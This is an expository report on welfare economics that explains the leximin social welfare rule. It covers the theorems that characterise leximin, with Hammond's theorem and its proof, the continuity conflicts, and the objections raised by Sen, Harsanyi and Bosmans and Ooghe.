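# Axiomatic characterisations of the leximin social welfare rule

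## What is the leximin rule, and what does it mean to characterise it?

The leximin rule is a criterion in welfare economics and social choice theory for judging which of two social states is better. It compares the worst-off person in each state and favours the state in which that person has the higher welfare. If those two people are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off in each state, then the third, and so on until a difference appears. "Leximin" is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the rule works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

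Since the 1970s, economists have proved several theorems that each list a set of axioms and show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies all of them. The lists have little in common. Some contain a strong demand for equality, while others contain almost nothing of the kind.

### The rule and three rivals

In a society of n people, a *welfare vector* u = (u₁, …, uₙ) lists everyone's welfare in one social state, where the number uᵢ measures person i's welfare. Sorting these numbers from lowest to highest gives u[1] ≤ u[2] ≤ … ≤ u[n]. The positions in the sorted list are called *ranks*, with the worst-off person at rank 1 and the best-off at rank n. The same person may be at rank 1 in one state and at rank n in another.

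Leximin places u strictly above v if there is some rank k with u[k] > v[k], while u[j] = v[j] at every rank j below k. It treats u and v as equally good only when their sorted lists are identical.

This report compares leximin with three other rules. Maximin compares only u[1] with v[1]. Leximax reverses leximin by starting from the best-off rank and working down. Utilitarianism compares the sums of welfare. Each of the four rules gives a different ranking of the vectors A = (2, 5, 9), B = (2, 4, 30) and C = (1, 20, 20).

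| Rule | What decides | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | A and B tie at 2, then 5 beats 4; C has only 1 at the bottom | A, B, C |
| Maximin | lowest levels 2, 2 and 1 | A and B tie, then C |
| Leximax | highest levels 9, 30 and 20 | B, C, A |
| Utilitarianism | sums 16, 36 and 41 | C, B, A |

The move from B to A gives the second person one unit and takes 21 from the third. Leximin ranks A above B, and would still do so if the third person lost 21 million. This is the standard objection to the rule. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) record that critics object to both maximin and leximin for putting the slightest gain to the least advantaged ahead of very large losses to everybody else. They also note a more extreme egalitarianism, which would lower some people's welfare merely to narrow the gaps. Leximin never recommends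 lowering anyone's welfare when nobody benefits.

No numerical formula reproduces leximin exactly, a result that *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) credits to the economist Hervé Moulin. The proof needs only two people. For each real number t, leximin ranks (t, t+2) strictly above (t, t+1), so a formula would have to give the first vector a higher score, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of t could not overlap, because the worst-off person is better off when t is higher, so both scores would be higher than both scores for any lower t. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

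A weighted sum can approximate leximin, though. If rank 1 has weight 1, rank 2 has weight α and rank 3 has weight α², then A scores 2 + 5α + 9α² and B scores 2 + 4α + 30α², so A scores higher for any positive α below 1/21. If the 30 in B were 3,000, α would have to be below 1/2,991. As α approaches zero, the weighted sum ranks more and more pairs as leximin does, but no single positive α works for every pair.

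### Where the rule came from

The focus on the worst-off comes from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, in work of 1966, and the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's "difference principle" ranks welfare vector u above v whenever the worst-off fare better in u. D'Aspremont (1985) points out in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* that this ranking is incomplete, because it does not rank vectors in which the worst-off are equally well off. Amartya Sen completed the ranking in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), which preceded Rawls's book but drew on ideas in his earlier articles. Sen also coined the rule's name, and Kolm extended the study of the rule in the early 1970s.

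Rawls would not have accepted the rule in quite this form, because his principle concerns the distribution of "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities and income, and he did not want society to compare how satisfied people are. The same theorems hold if the numbers form an index of primary goods, which is why d'Aspremont and Gevers call them "evaluation" numbers instead of utilities.

### From social states to welfare vectors

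People choose between taxes, hospitals and roads rather than lists of numbers, so we need a reason to ignore everything about a social state except its welfare vector.

Sen's framework makes the question precise. Picture a table with a row for each social state and a column for each person, where each cell holds that person's welfare in that state. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that takes any such table and returns a ranking of the states. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that with at least three states the following conditions leave only the welfare numbers to matter:

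- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking for every logically possible table.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two states depends only on the two rows for those states, whatever the other rows contain.
- Strong Pareto: if nobody is worse off in x than in y and somebody is better off, x is strictly better; and if everybody is equally well off in both, x and y are equally good.

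Suppose the rule ranks state x above state y in a table where x has the vector A and y has B. If the two rows are exchanged, so that y has A and x has B, the rule cannot still rank x above y on other grounds, such as x being the status quo. The proof uses a third state z.

1. Take a table in which x and z both have A, and y has B. By independence x is still above y. By strong Pareto z is exactly as good as x. So z is above y.
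2. Take a table in which z has A, and x and y both have B. By independence z is still above y. By strong Pareto x is exactly as good as y. So z is above x.
3. Take a table in which y and z both have A, and x has B. By independence z is still above x. By strong Pareto y is exactly as good as z. So y is above x.

The ranking here depends on the vectors, not on the names of the states. The argument needs unrestricted domain because the rule must rank the states in each of these made-up tables. It also needs a third state, because with only two, independence imposes no restriction and a rule could favour x whenever strong Pareto allows it.

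Once only welfare vectors count, the rule reduces to a single ranking of all such vectors, called a *social welfare ordering*. Economists call this reduction *welfarism*. Nearly all the theorems in this field concern social welfare orderings, because they are much easier to handle than a rule for every table.

Welfarism has a drawback, which Sen illustrated with an example that d'Aspremont retells. In the first state, a rich person has welfare 10 and a poor person has 4. In the second, they have 8 and 7. The change could come from a redistributive tax, or from an accident in which a cheerful, prosperous motorcyclist falls into a ditch and a miserable pedestrian enjoys the sight. Leximin ranks the second state higher, since 7 exceeds 4, and so does utilitarianism, since 15 exceeds 14. Under welfarism, anyone who approves of the tax given these numbers must also call the accident an improvement,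 although many people will want to consider the source of the pedestrian's pleasure before counting it.

Paul Samuelson argued that conditions comparing different tables have no place in welfare economics, because it deals with one given set of individual preferences. Kevin Roberts, Robert Pollak and others responded by deriving a ranking of vectors from a single set of preferences. They needed a rich enough collection of states and an explicit assumption that only welfare matters, and Samuelson objected to that assumption too. The reduction to vectors is therefore a substantive moral premise, which every theorem about leximin orderings takes for granted.

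### The axioms

Most of the characterisations draw on a common stock of axioms, which can now be stated directly for vectors.

- Completeness: for any two vectors, either one is better or they are equally good. Strong Pareto taken alone does not give a complete ranking, since the second person prefers A to B and the third prefers B to A. A ranking that is reflexive and transitive but may leave such gaps is a *quasi-ordering*.
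- Strong Pareto: (2, 5, 9) is strictly better than (2, 4, 9), because one person gains and nobody loses. Maximin fails here, as it calls the two equally good.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody is better off, the vector is strictly better, so (3, 6, 10) beats (2, 5, 9). Maximin passes this test.
- Anonymity: swapping welfare levels between people makes no difference, so (9, 2, 5) is exactly as good as (2, 5, 9).
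- Separability: people whose welfare is the same in both vectors do not affect the ranking. The first person has 2 in both A and B, so raising that 2 to 10 in both must leave the verdict alone.
- Continuity: a small enough change in welfare never reverses a strict ranking. If A is strictly better than B, it must still be strictly better than (2.0001, 4, 30), or at any rate than a vector with a still smaller increase in the first place.

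Leximin violates continuity. It places A above B, yet any increase in B's lowest number, however small, reverses the ranking. Maximin is continuous but violates separability. It ranks A and B as equal, but if the first person's number is changed to 10 in both, it prefers (10, 5, 9) to (10, 4, 30), because the lowest numbers are now 5 and 4. The extra comparisons that turn maximin into leximin make the rule satisfy strong Pareto and separability, but they also make it violate continuity.

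Strong Pareto and anonymity are the least disputed items on the list. Together they imply that u is better than v whenever u is at least as high at every rank and higher at one, which neither implies alone. But they don't determine how to order A, B and C, because in any pair of these vectors, each is higher than the other at some rank. Any theorem that singles out leximin needs a further condition to decide such cases.

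Separability has a practical appeal, since it lets people evaluate a local project without knowing the welfare of those it does not affect. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose we compare (10, 20, 90, 100) with (8, 30, 90, 100), using a weighted sum that puts 0.7 on the worst-off rank and 0.1 on each of the others. The first vector scores higher, by 28 to 27.6. If the two unaffected people fall from 90 and 100 to 1 and 0 in both vectors, the second scores higher, by 3.9 to 3.1. The person with 10 or 8 is no longer the worst-off, so their loss of two units has less weight. Separability forbids this reversal, but somebody who cares about a person's relative position will find it sensible.

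### Which comparisons may the rule use?

The remaining axioms concern the meaning of the numbers. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as one of 10 degrees, because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit. Welfare numbers raise the same problem. An *invariance axiom* requires the social ranking to stay the same under every change of scale in a given class. In effect, the rule may use only the comparisons that all these changes preserve.

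*Ordinal level comparability* permits any strictly increasing function φ, as long as the same φ applies to everybody. These functions preserve who is better off than whom, but not by how much. *Cardinal full comparability* permits only functions of the form a + bu, with the same a and the same positive b for everybody. These preserve both comparisons of levels and ratios of gains and losses.

In the move from A to C, the first person loses 1 and the second gains 15. On the scale 10 + 2u, the loss is 2 and the gain is 30, which is still 15 times as large. But the ordinal axiom permits any strictly increasing function, including one that subtracts 50 from every level below 2 and leaves the rest unchanged. This function turns C into (−49, 20, 20), so the first person now loses 51 while the second still gains 15. The sum for C drops from 41 to −9, below A's 16. Utilitarianism therefore switches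 from preferring C to preferring A, which violates the ordinal axiom. Leximin uses only the order of the levels, so it prefers A to C on all of these scales.

The ordinal axiom is the more demanding of the two because it assumes less about what can be measured, and so allows a rule to use less information. It requires a rule's rankings to stay the same under every strictly increasing function of utility, including every function a + bu with positive b. Any rule that satisfies the ordinal axiom therefore satisfies the other one too, but the converse is false.

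| | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Separability | Continuity | Ordinal level comparability | Cardinal full comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximax | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

A still stronger axiom allows a different increasing function for each person, which rules out all comparisons between people. This is the setting of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As d'Aspremont and Gevers restate the theorem in their 1977 paper, under this axiom only dictatorship satisfies independence and strong Pareto. In a dictatorship, the same individual's strict preferences always prevail. Leximin requires comparisons between people to identify the worst-off.

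### What a characterisation theorem proves

A characterisation of leximin states that a ranking satisfies a given list of axioms *if and only if* it is leximin. The "if" part says that leximin satisfies every axiom on the list, which usually takes a few lines to check. This rules out the possibility that the axioms contradict each other, in which case no rule would satisfy them all. The "only if" part says that no other ranking satisfies the whole list. The proof takes two arbitrary vectors that leximin ranks in a certain order and shows that the axioms force the same order. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, calls the first part trivial in a single sentence and devotes the rest of the proof to the second.

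That proof also derives completeness instead of assuming it. Sakamoto starts from a quasi-ordering, which may leave some pairs of vectors unranked, and the other axioms then determine the ranking of every pair for the same population.

Some results show only that every rule satisfying certain axioms belongs to a given family, and other members of that family may violate the axioms. For example, Sakamoto's 2024 paper includes a theorem that any ordering with strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and cardinal full comparability is leximin, leximax or weakly utilitarian. *Weak utilitarianism* covers every rule that ranks a larger sum of utilities strictly higher, however it ranks equal sums. A rule that breaks those ties in favour of a particular named person is therefore weakly utilitarian but not anonymous.

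A rule can have many characterisations, because any set of its properties that excludes every other rule is enough to characterise it. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove two such theorems for leximin. Both use independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. The first adds a severe equity axiom and needs neither separability nor any invariance axiom. The second replaces the equity axiom with separability, ordinal level comparability and a minimal condition that only rules out leximax.

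Leximin is the only rule that satisfies every axiom on either list, so the two lists are logically equivalent, and anyone who accepts all of one is committed to all of the other. One list can still be much more persuasive, because a reader may find each of its axioms plausible but doubt the first axiom on the other. Someone who is sure that B is better than A, because 21 units matter more than one, must reject at least one axiom from each list.

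Sakamoto's 2025 paper sorts the known characterisations into four kinds. The first, following Peter Hammond's 1976 work, adds a strong equity requirement to the standard axioms, such as Hammond equity, which favours the worse-off of two people in conflict whatever the amounts at stake. The second allows comparisons of welfare levels only. This leads towards rank dictatorship, where one fixed rank always decides, and adding separability and excluding leximax leads to leximin. The third also allows comparisons of gains. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that the standard axioms and separability then yield leximin, leximax or weak utilitarianism. The fourth and most recent is Sakamoto's own. It combines a strong requirement that many small losses not outweigh one person's gain with replication invariance, which requires that copying the whole population leave the ranking unchanged.

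## Why does always siding with the worse-off of two people lead to leximin?

Suppose a change affects only two people. The worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, but the latter still ends up at least as well off as the former. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed that such a change never makes society worse, however small the gain and however large the loss. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with strong Pareto and anonymity, even in a society of millions.

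### Hammond equity and the Pigou–Dalton transfer

*Hammond equity* ranks a welfare vector u at least as high as v whenever two people i and j have vᵢ < uᵢ ≤ uⱼ < vⱼ and everybody else has the same welfare in both. Sakamoto (2020) gives the axiom in this form in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) use a slightly narrower version in *A characterization of maximin*, which requires uᵢ < uⱼ. The proofs below work with either version.

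An older and milder principle concerns the *Pigou–Dalton transfer*, in which the worse-off person gains exactly what the better-off person loses and the two do not change places. For example, a transfer of 2 turns (1, 9) into (3, 7) and leaves the total at 10. Hammond equity implies that (3, 7) is no worse than (1, 9). It also implies that (1.1, 2) is no worse than (1, 9), although the first person gains only 0.1, the second loses 7 and the total falls from 10 to 3.1. Bosmans and Ooghe describe such a change as a leaky transfer, and here more than 98 per cent of what the second person loses never reaches the first. A utilitarian can accept every Pigou–Dalton transfer, since the total stays the same, but will reject this leaky one.

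### The weak version and the strict version

Hammond's axiom requires only that the change be "no worse", which allows a tie. A rule that treated all vectors as equally good would therefore satisfy it. Maximin also satisfies it, because raising the worse-off of two people can never reduce the lowest welfare in society if the other person remains at least as well off as the one who gains.

In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers used a stricter axiom, which Sakamoto calls *extreme equity*. It requires the change to be strictly better. Maximin violates it because it ranks (2, 4, 30) and (2, 5, 9) as equal, although the second vector is better for the worse-off of the two people affected.

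As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, their strict version of the axiom is stronger than Hammond's, but the two are equivalent given strong Pareto. Take the move from (1, 9) to (1.1, 2). By Hammond equity, (1.05, 2) is at least as good as (1, 9). By strong Pareto, (1.1, 2) is strictly better than (1.05, 2), because the first person gains and nobody loses. So (1.1, 2) is strictly better than (1, 9). The same argument always works, because there is always some level between the worse-off person's old welfare and their new one. Without strong Pareto, the choice of version matters, since only the strict one is incompatible with continuity on its own.

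### The proof

By Hammond's theorem, a ranking satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity if and only if it is leximin. Leximin clearly satisfies all three. Showing that no other ranking does is harder, because leximin ranks vectors that differ for any number of people, whereas Hammond equity applies only to vectors that differ for exactly two.

Take (1, 9, 9, 9) and (2, 4, 4, 4). Leximin prefers the second, although three people each lose 5 so that one can gain 1. Hammond equity does not apply directly because the change affects four people, but a chain of smaller changes connects the two vectors.

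| Vector | Change from the previous vector | Why it is no worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9, 9, 9) | start | | 28 |
| (1.25, 4, 9, 9) | first person gains 0.25, second loses 5 | Hammond equity | 23.25 |
| (1.5, 4, 4, 9) | first person gains 0.25, third loses 5 | Hammond equity | 18.5 |
| (1.75, 4, 4, 4) | first person gains 0.25, fourth loses 5 | Hammond equity | 13.75 |
| (2, 4, 4, 4) | first person gains 0.25 | strong Pareto (strictly better) | 14 |

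The last vector is strictly better than the first by transitivity. The general proof works the same way. Let u and v be any two vectors.

1. By anonymity, rearranging a vector makes no difference, so write both in order from worst-off to best-off. If the two lists are now identical, u and v are equally good, as leximin says.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest rank k at which they differ, and let u be the vector with the higher welfare there. Leximin prefers u. The task is to show that the axioms do too.
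3. Start from v and look for people above rank k who have more in v than in u. If there are none, u is at least as high as v everywhere and higher at k, so strong Pareto settles the matter.
4. If there are some, take them one at a time. Lower each to their level in u, and at the same time raise the person at rank k slightly, always stopping short of uₖ. Everyone above rank k has at least uₖ in u, so the person who loses remains better off than the person who gains. Hammond equity therefore makes each step no worse.
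5. At the end of the chain, nobody has more than in u, and the person at rank k still has less. Strong Pareto makes u strictly better than this last vector. By transitivity, u is strictly better than v.

The chain has one step for each person who loses, and the worst-off person's total gain is divided among the steps. If there were a million people at 9 instead of three people, the argument would need a million steps. Each step would lower one person by 5 units and raise the worst-off person by, on average, less than a millionth of a unit. So the proof depends on Hammond equity holding however small the gain is.

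The axiom would not be enough to give leximin if it limited how large the better-off person's loss could be relative to the worse-off person's gain. Suppose it applied only when the loss was at most 100 times the gain. The weighted sum from the previous section, with weights 1, α, α² and so on up the ranks, satisfies this version when α is 1/100, and it also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. But it gives (1, 1000) a score of 11 and (2, 3) a score of 2.03, so it ranks (1, 1000) higher, while leximin ranks (2, 3) higher.

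### What the proof does not use

The proof never changes the scale of welfare, so it needs no invariance axiom. D'Aspremont and Gevers take this as a sign of how strong their equity axiom is, and they observe that separability is not among the axioms either. Completeness also need not be assumed. Step 1 or the later steps rank any two vectors, so a quasi-ordering that satisfies the three axioms must be complete.

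The absence of an invariance axiom makes the result stronger than it was in Hammond's original setting. Hammond started from a single ranking of positions, where a position means being a particular person in a particular state. Such a ranking might place being Ann in state x above being Bob in state y, but it could not show by how much. His conditions were unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant alternatives, a Pareto condition, a symmetry condition between people and the equity axiom. A rule in this setting could not have weighed gains against losses. D'Aspremont and Gevers translated the argument into welfare numbers and found that it still holds. The three axioms therefore imply leximin even when the rule is allowed to use the exact size of each person's gains and losses.

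All three are necessary, because for each one there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the other two.

- Maximin satisfies anonymity and Hammond equity but not strong Pareto.
- Leximin with ties broken by name satisfies strong Pareto and Hammond equity but not anonymity. This rule follows leximin whenever the sorted lists differ. When they are the same, it prefers the vector that gives more to the first person on a fixed list of names, then to the second, and so on. It therefore ranks (9, 5, 2) above (2, 5, 9).
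- Utilitarianism satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto but not Hammond equity, as the move from (1, 9) to (1.1, 2) showed.

### Strasnick's result

Stephen Strasnick was working on the same problem at Harvard. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2016) recalls that Strasnick's dissertation committee was Rawls, Robert Nozick and Kenneth Arrow, and that the dissertation set out to prove Rawls's difference principle formally. D'Aspremont and Gevers cite a 1975 manuscript in which Strasnick independently reached a theorem close to one of theirs, and report that Hammond acknowledged a debt to Strasnick.

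According to Bosmans and Ooghe, the version of the proof that Strasnick published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1976 characterises maximin rather than leximin. Its main requirement is that equally well-off people have equal claims to additional benefits, even if the benefits differ in size. Suppose two people both have 5, and society can raise either the first to 6 or the second to 50. If their claims are equal, (6, 5) and (5, 50) should be equally good. Maximin ranks them equally because the lowest level is 5 in both. Leximin ranks (5, 50) higher because the lowest levels are tied and the next level is 50 rather than 6.

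Strasnick and Hammond both ignore the amounts at stake, but Strasnick does so when people start out equally well off and Hammond when one is worse off than the other. Strasnick's condition is arguably harder to accept, since it treats a gain of 1 and a gain of 45 as equally good when everyone starts out equally well off. Wolff remembers reading the article and feeling that something was wrong with the proof.

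### The people who are not involved

In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen divided the derivation of leximin into two stages so that readers could judge them separately. The first concerns a society of only two people. Sen proves that (2, 4) is better than (1, 9) by comparing both with a third state, such as (1.25, 1.5). By Equity, the third state is no worse than (1, 9), and both people are better off in (2, 4) than in the third state. Sen thought the case for leximin was strongest in this two-person stage.

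The second stage extends the rule to larger societies with an axiom that Sen calls "binary build-up". Take two states in which each person has the same rank in both, and a collection of pairs that together include the whole society. If the first state is at least as good as the second for every pair in the collection, it is at least as good for everyone together. Utilitarianism violates this when, for example, one person gains 3 and two others lose 2 each. The gainer and either loser together gain 1, but all three together lose 1. Binary build-up rules out adding the two losses together. Sen found it "in some ways the least persuasive" of the axioms, and doubted that one person's interests should prevail over those of everyone else in a society of a billion.

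Hammond's theorem assumes no such axiom, and no separability axiom either. But Sen pointed out that Hammond equity already contains a form of separability, because it settles a two-person conflict the same way however many bystanders there are and however well off they are. Every step of the chain in the proof relies on this. When the third person loses 5, the second person, who lost 5 earlier, is treated as a bystander. Someone could therefore accept the equity axiom for a society of two and still reject it in the form that Hammond needs.

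Bosmans and Ooghe give an example in which the bystanders seem to matter. Hammond equity favours a move from (10, 100, 1000, 1000) to (11, 11, 1000, 1000), because the worse-off of the first two people gains and the two end up level. But the second person falls much further behind the two people with 1000. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, rises from about 0.46 to 0.49, and several other common measures rise as well. An egalitarian who cares about inequality across the whole society can therefore oppose the move, even without counting the 89 units that the second person loses. Hammond equity fits better with a concern for whoever is worse off in a given conflict than with a concern for overall equality.

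The bystanders are only part of the explanation, though. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that the step from pairs to the whole society also works for other ideas of equity. Suppose that people's welfare can take any pattern, that social choice rests on comparisons of welfare levels, and that independence of irrelevant alternatives holds. Then if choices are equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, they are equitable in the same sense in every case. This holds both for leximin and for the much weaker idea that two states are equally good if they differ only in who occupies which position. For this weaker idea the extension is harmless, since a series of swaps between two people can produce any rearrangement of a whole society.

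Utilitarians can also extend their verdicts from pairs to whole populations. If they are indifferent to any transfer between two people that preserves the pair's total, they must be indifferent between any two vectors with the same sum, because a series of such transfers connects them. Ignoring bystanders leads to sacrificing a billion people's interests only when the verdict on each pair already doesn't depend on the size of the gains and losses.

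### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi, an economist and defender of utilitarianism, made this same point against Rawls. His paper *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) contains two separate objections, only one of which affects Hammond's theorem.

The first concerns choice under uncertainty. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and assumed that they would choose by looking at the worst that could happen. Harsanyi replied that nobody sensible chooses this way. By that rule, someone in New York who was offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was. This is a good argument against Rawls's derivation, but Hammond's axioms avoid the problem because they lead to leximin without mentioning uncertainty.

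Harsanyi's second attack is about distribution. He imagines a society of two people whose material needs are met, with some money left over that can go to only one of them. It could pay for lessons in higher mathematics for A, who has exceptional talent and longs to study, or for training for B, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. Harsanyi thinks utilitarianism and common sense both favour A, whereas the difference principle favours B.

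Hammond equity gives the same answer as the difference principle. If the lessons lead to welfare levels of 10 for B and 90 for A, and the training to 10.1 and 50, B is worse off than A either way and gains from the training, so the axiom implies that the training is no worse. With strong Pareto, it is strictly better. In Harsanyi's larger example, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but only if many brilliant students lost all higher education. The difference principle still requires the treatment, no matter how many students there are. The chain of two-person changes leads from the smaller case to the same conclusion.

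Harsanyi's best-known example is less effective against leximin. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. A is otherwise healthy, while B has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the drug to B, who is less fortunate. But Hammond equity applies only if B is worse off than A whoever gets the drug. If we measure welfare by the life each has left, B is better off than A when B gets the drug, because A dies at once. The worse-off patient in each outcome is then the one who dies now, so leximin compares the survivors and gives the drug to A, who has decades to live. Leximin would give the drug to B if we measured welfare over whole lives and B's life was worse than A's even when B got the drug.

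Rawls was aware of implications like those in the education case and accepted them. He held that letting A's larger benefit outweigh B's smaller one would treat B merely as a means, contrary to Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves. Harsanyi answers that B has no prior right to the resources, and that refusing them to B does not use B for anything. He adds that if refusing them did treat B as a means, putting B's trivial need before A's important one would treat A as a means even more. The second reply seems right, because Kant's principle requires us to take both people seriously, not to ignore how much each would lose.

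Rawls also warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as all theories presumably are. Harsanyi accepts this for minor details but not for a theory's basic principles. The distinction matters for Hammond's theorem because the education case is a direct instance of Hammond equity, one of the theorem's three axioms. Someone who would pay for the mathematics lessons has rejected that axiom, so the theorem gives them no reason to accept leximin.

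### Do the sizes of gains and losses mean anything?

One reply to Harsanyi is that we can say A would lose more than B would gain only if we can compare differences in welfare between people. Sen argues that if we can compare only levels, the objection fails, because there are no sizes of gains and losses to compare. Bosmans and Ooghe report that Hammond likewise argued in 1991 that the axiom is demanding only if differences are comparable.

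In the move from (1, 9) to (1.1, 2), for instance, the first person gains 0.1 and the second loses 7. Relabelling the levels 1, 1.1, 2 and 9 as 1, 100, 101 and 102 keeps their order but makes the gain 99 and the loss 1. If only the order has meaning, we cannot say that the second person loses more than the first gains.

Harsanyi concedes in a footnote that his argument presupposes comparisons between people, "at least in a rough and ready sense". Rough comparisons are enough for the extreme cases. Suppose we know only that one unit of the second person's welfare is worth between a tenth of a unit and ten units of the first person's. The loss of 7 is then worth at least 0.7, which is seven times the gain. Sen notes that even partial comparability of units allows some totals to be ranked. To defend Hammond equity against the education case on grounds of measurement, we would have to say that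 there is no sense in which years of mathematics matter more to A than tying shoelaces does to B, and few people would say that in ordinary life.

The reply also gives no reason to favour the worse-off person. It only rules out the objection that the better-off person loses more than the worse-off person gains, since we cannot make that comparison if only welfare levels are comparable. Leximax uses only levels too, and it always favours the better-off person.

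Some people will side with the worse-off for moral reasons, whether or not gains and losses can be compared between people. Sen imagines a speaker who cannot make such comparisons on weekdays but can at weekends. On Saturday, the speaker assigns two people welfare levels of 0 and 10 in one state and 2 and 5 in another, and recommends the second state, knowing that its total is 7 instead of 10. This position is coherent, and many people would share it when the loss is two and a half times the gain, but Hammond equity requires the same choice even when the loss is a million times the gain.

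Even then, the axiom takes no account of why one person is better off than another. Sen observes that it disregards desert, as utilitarianism does. Sakamoto raises a similar worry about the Pigou–Dalton principle, using the example of two people with the same abilities, circumstances and personality whose welfare differs only because one has worked harder. It is not obvious that society should narrow that gap. Narrowing it would be acceptable under Hammond equity even if almost everything taken from the harder worker were lost.

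## Can a weaker or different equity axiom do the same job?

Hammond equity is hard to accept because it lets any gain to the worse-off of two people justify any loss to the better-off one. Several milder or differently motivated axioms have almost the same consequences. Combined with a Pareto axiom, most of them give the worst-off person absolute priority but do not determine how to rank two states in which the worst-off are equally well off. Another axiom has to settle those ties, and that axiom determines whether the rule is maximin, leximin or something else.

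### Continuity or strong Pareto

Sakamoto uses two vectors, (1, 2) and (1, 3), to show that no rule can satisfy Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together. By strong Pareto, (1, 3) is strictly better than (1, 2). By Hammond equity and strong Pareto, every vector (1 + ε, 2) with ε between 0 and 1 is strictly better than (1, 3). These vectors approach (1, 2) as ε shrinks, so by continuity (1, 2) is at least as good as (1, 3), which contradicts the first step. Any two of the three axioms are compatible, since leximin violates only continuity, maximin only strong Pareto, and utilitarianism only Hammond equity.

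The strict version of Hammond equity, under which the change is strictly better, conflicts with continuity even without a Pareto axiom. Sakamoto proves this for complete rankings in societies of more than three people.

1. Raise the second person to 3.5 and lower the third by a tiny amount. The strict axiom calls this an improvement however tiny the third person's loss is, so by continuity (1, 3.5, 5, 7) is at least as good as (1, 3, 5, 7).
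2. Now lower the second person from 3.5 back to 3 and raise the first by a tiny amount. This is also an improvement, so by continuity (1, 3, 5, 7) is at least as good as (1, 3.5, 5, 7). The two vectors are therefore equally good.
3. By the same reasoning, lowering the third person from 5 to 4.5 makes no difference. So (1, 3.5, 4.5, 7) is exactly as good as (1, 3, 5, 7).
4. But the strict axiom makes (1, 3.5, 4.5, 7) strictly better, because the second person gained and the third lost.

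The proof requires two people in the middle, each with somebody below and somebody above. In a society of three or fewer, a rule that ranks distributions higher when the gap between the best-off and the worst-off is smaller satisfies both axioms. This rule is unattractive because it ranks (1, 1, 1) above (5, 6, 7). The Pigou–Dalton principle causes no such conflict, since a weighted sum that puts more weight on lower ranks satisfies it and is continuous.

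The practical argument for continuity is that nobody can measure welfare exactly. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2013), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, point out that small measurement errors can change leximin's rankings, and suggest that this helps explain why applied work on climate change and equality of opportunity so often uses maximin.

### A weaker axiom that leads to maximin

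Bosmans and Ooghe wanted an equity axiom that an egalitarian could not object to. Their *weak Hammond equity* applies only when exactly one person is worst-off and everybody else shares the same higher level, both before and after the change. If the worst-off person gains and all the others lose but remain better off than that person, the new vector is at least as good as the old one. For example, (2, 4, 4, 4) is at least as good as (1, 9, 9, 9). Hammond equity implies the weak axiom, because a chain of two-person changes connects any two such vectors.

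Here there are no unaffected people for anyone to fall behind. Inequality falls by every measure that respects the Lorenz criterion, which compares distributions by the share of total welfare that goes to the worst-off person, to the two worst-off, and so on. In the example, the worst-off person's share rises from 1/28 to 1/7.

Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin is the only quasi-ordering that satisfies weak Hammond equity, weak Pareto, anonymity and continuity. Hammond's characterisation of leximin uses Hammond equity and strong Pareto instead of the weak versions, and does not assume continuity. The maximin result also holds with the original Hammond equity axiom, and they note that anonymity is then unnecessary if the ranking is complete.

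The first half of the proof shows that a state is strictly better whenever its worst-off person has more. For example, (3, 4, 5) is strictly better than (1, 20, 30).

| Vector | Change from the previous vector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 20, 30) | start | |
| (1.5, 31, 31) | everybody gains | strictly better, by weak Pareto |
| (2, 2.5, 2.5) | the worst-off person gains 0.5, the others lose 28.5 each | no worse, by weak Hammond equity |
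| (3, 4, 5) | everybody gains | strictly better, by weak Pareto |

Weak Hammond equity applies directly to very few pairs of vectors, but weak Pareto links any starting vector to one of these pairs and that pair to the destination, so the restriction achieves less than it seems to. For example, weak Hammond equity alone does not favour moving from (10, 100, 1000, 1000) to (11, 11, 1000, 1000), which increases inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient. Combined with anonymity and weak Pareto, however, it requires that move because the lowest value rises from 10 to 11.

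Continuity is used only in the second half, which deals with ties. Compare (2, 5, 9) with (2, 4, 30). Giving everybody in the first vector slightly more would make it strictly better than the second, and giving everybody slightly less would make it strictly worse, so by continuity the two are equally good.

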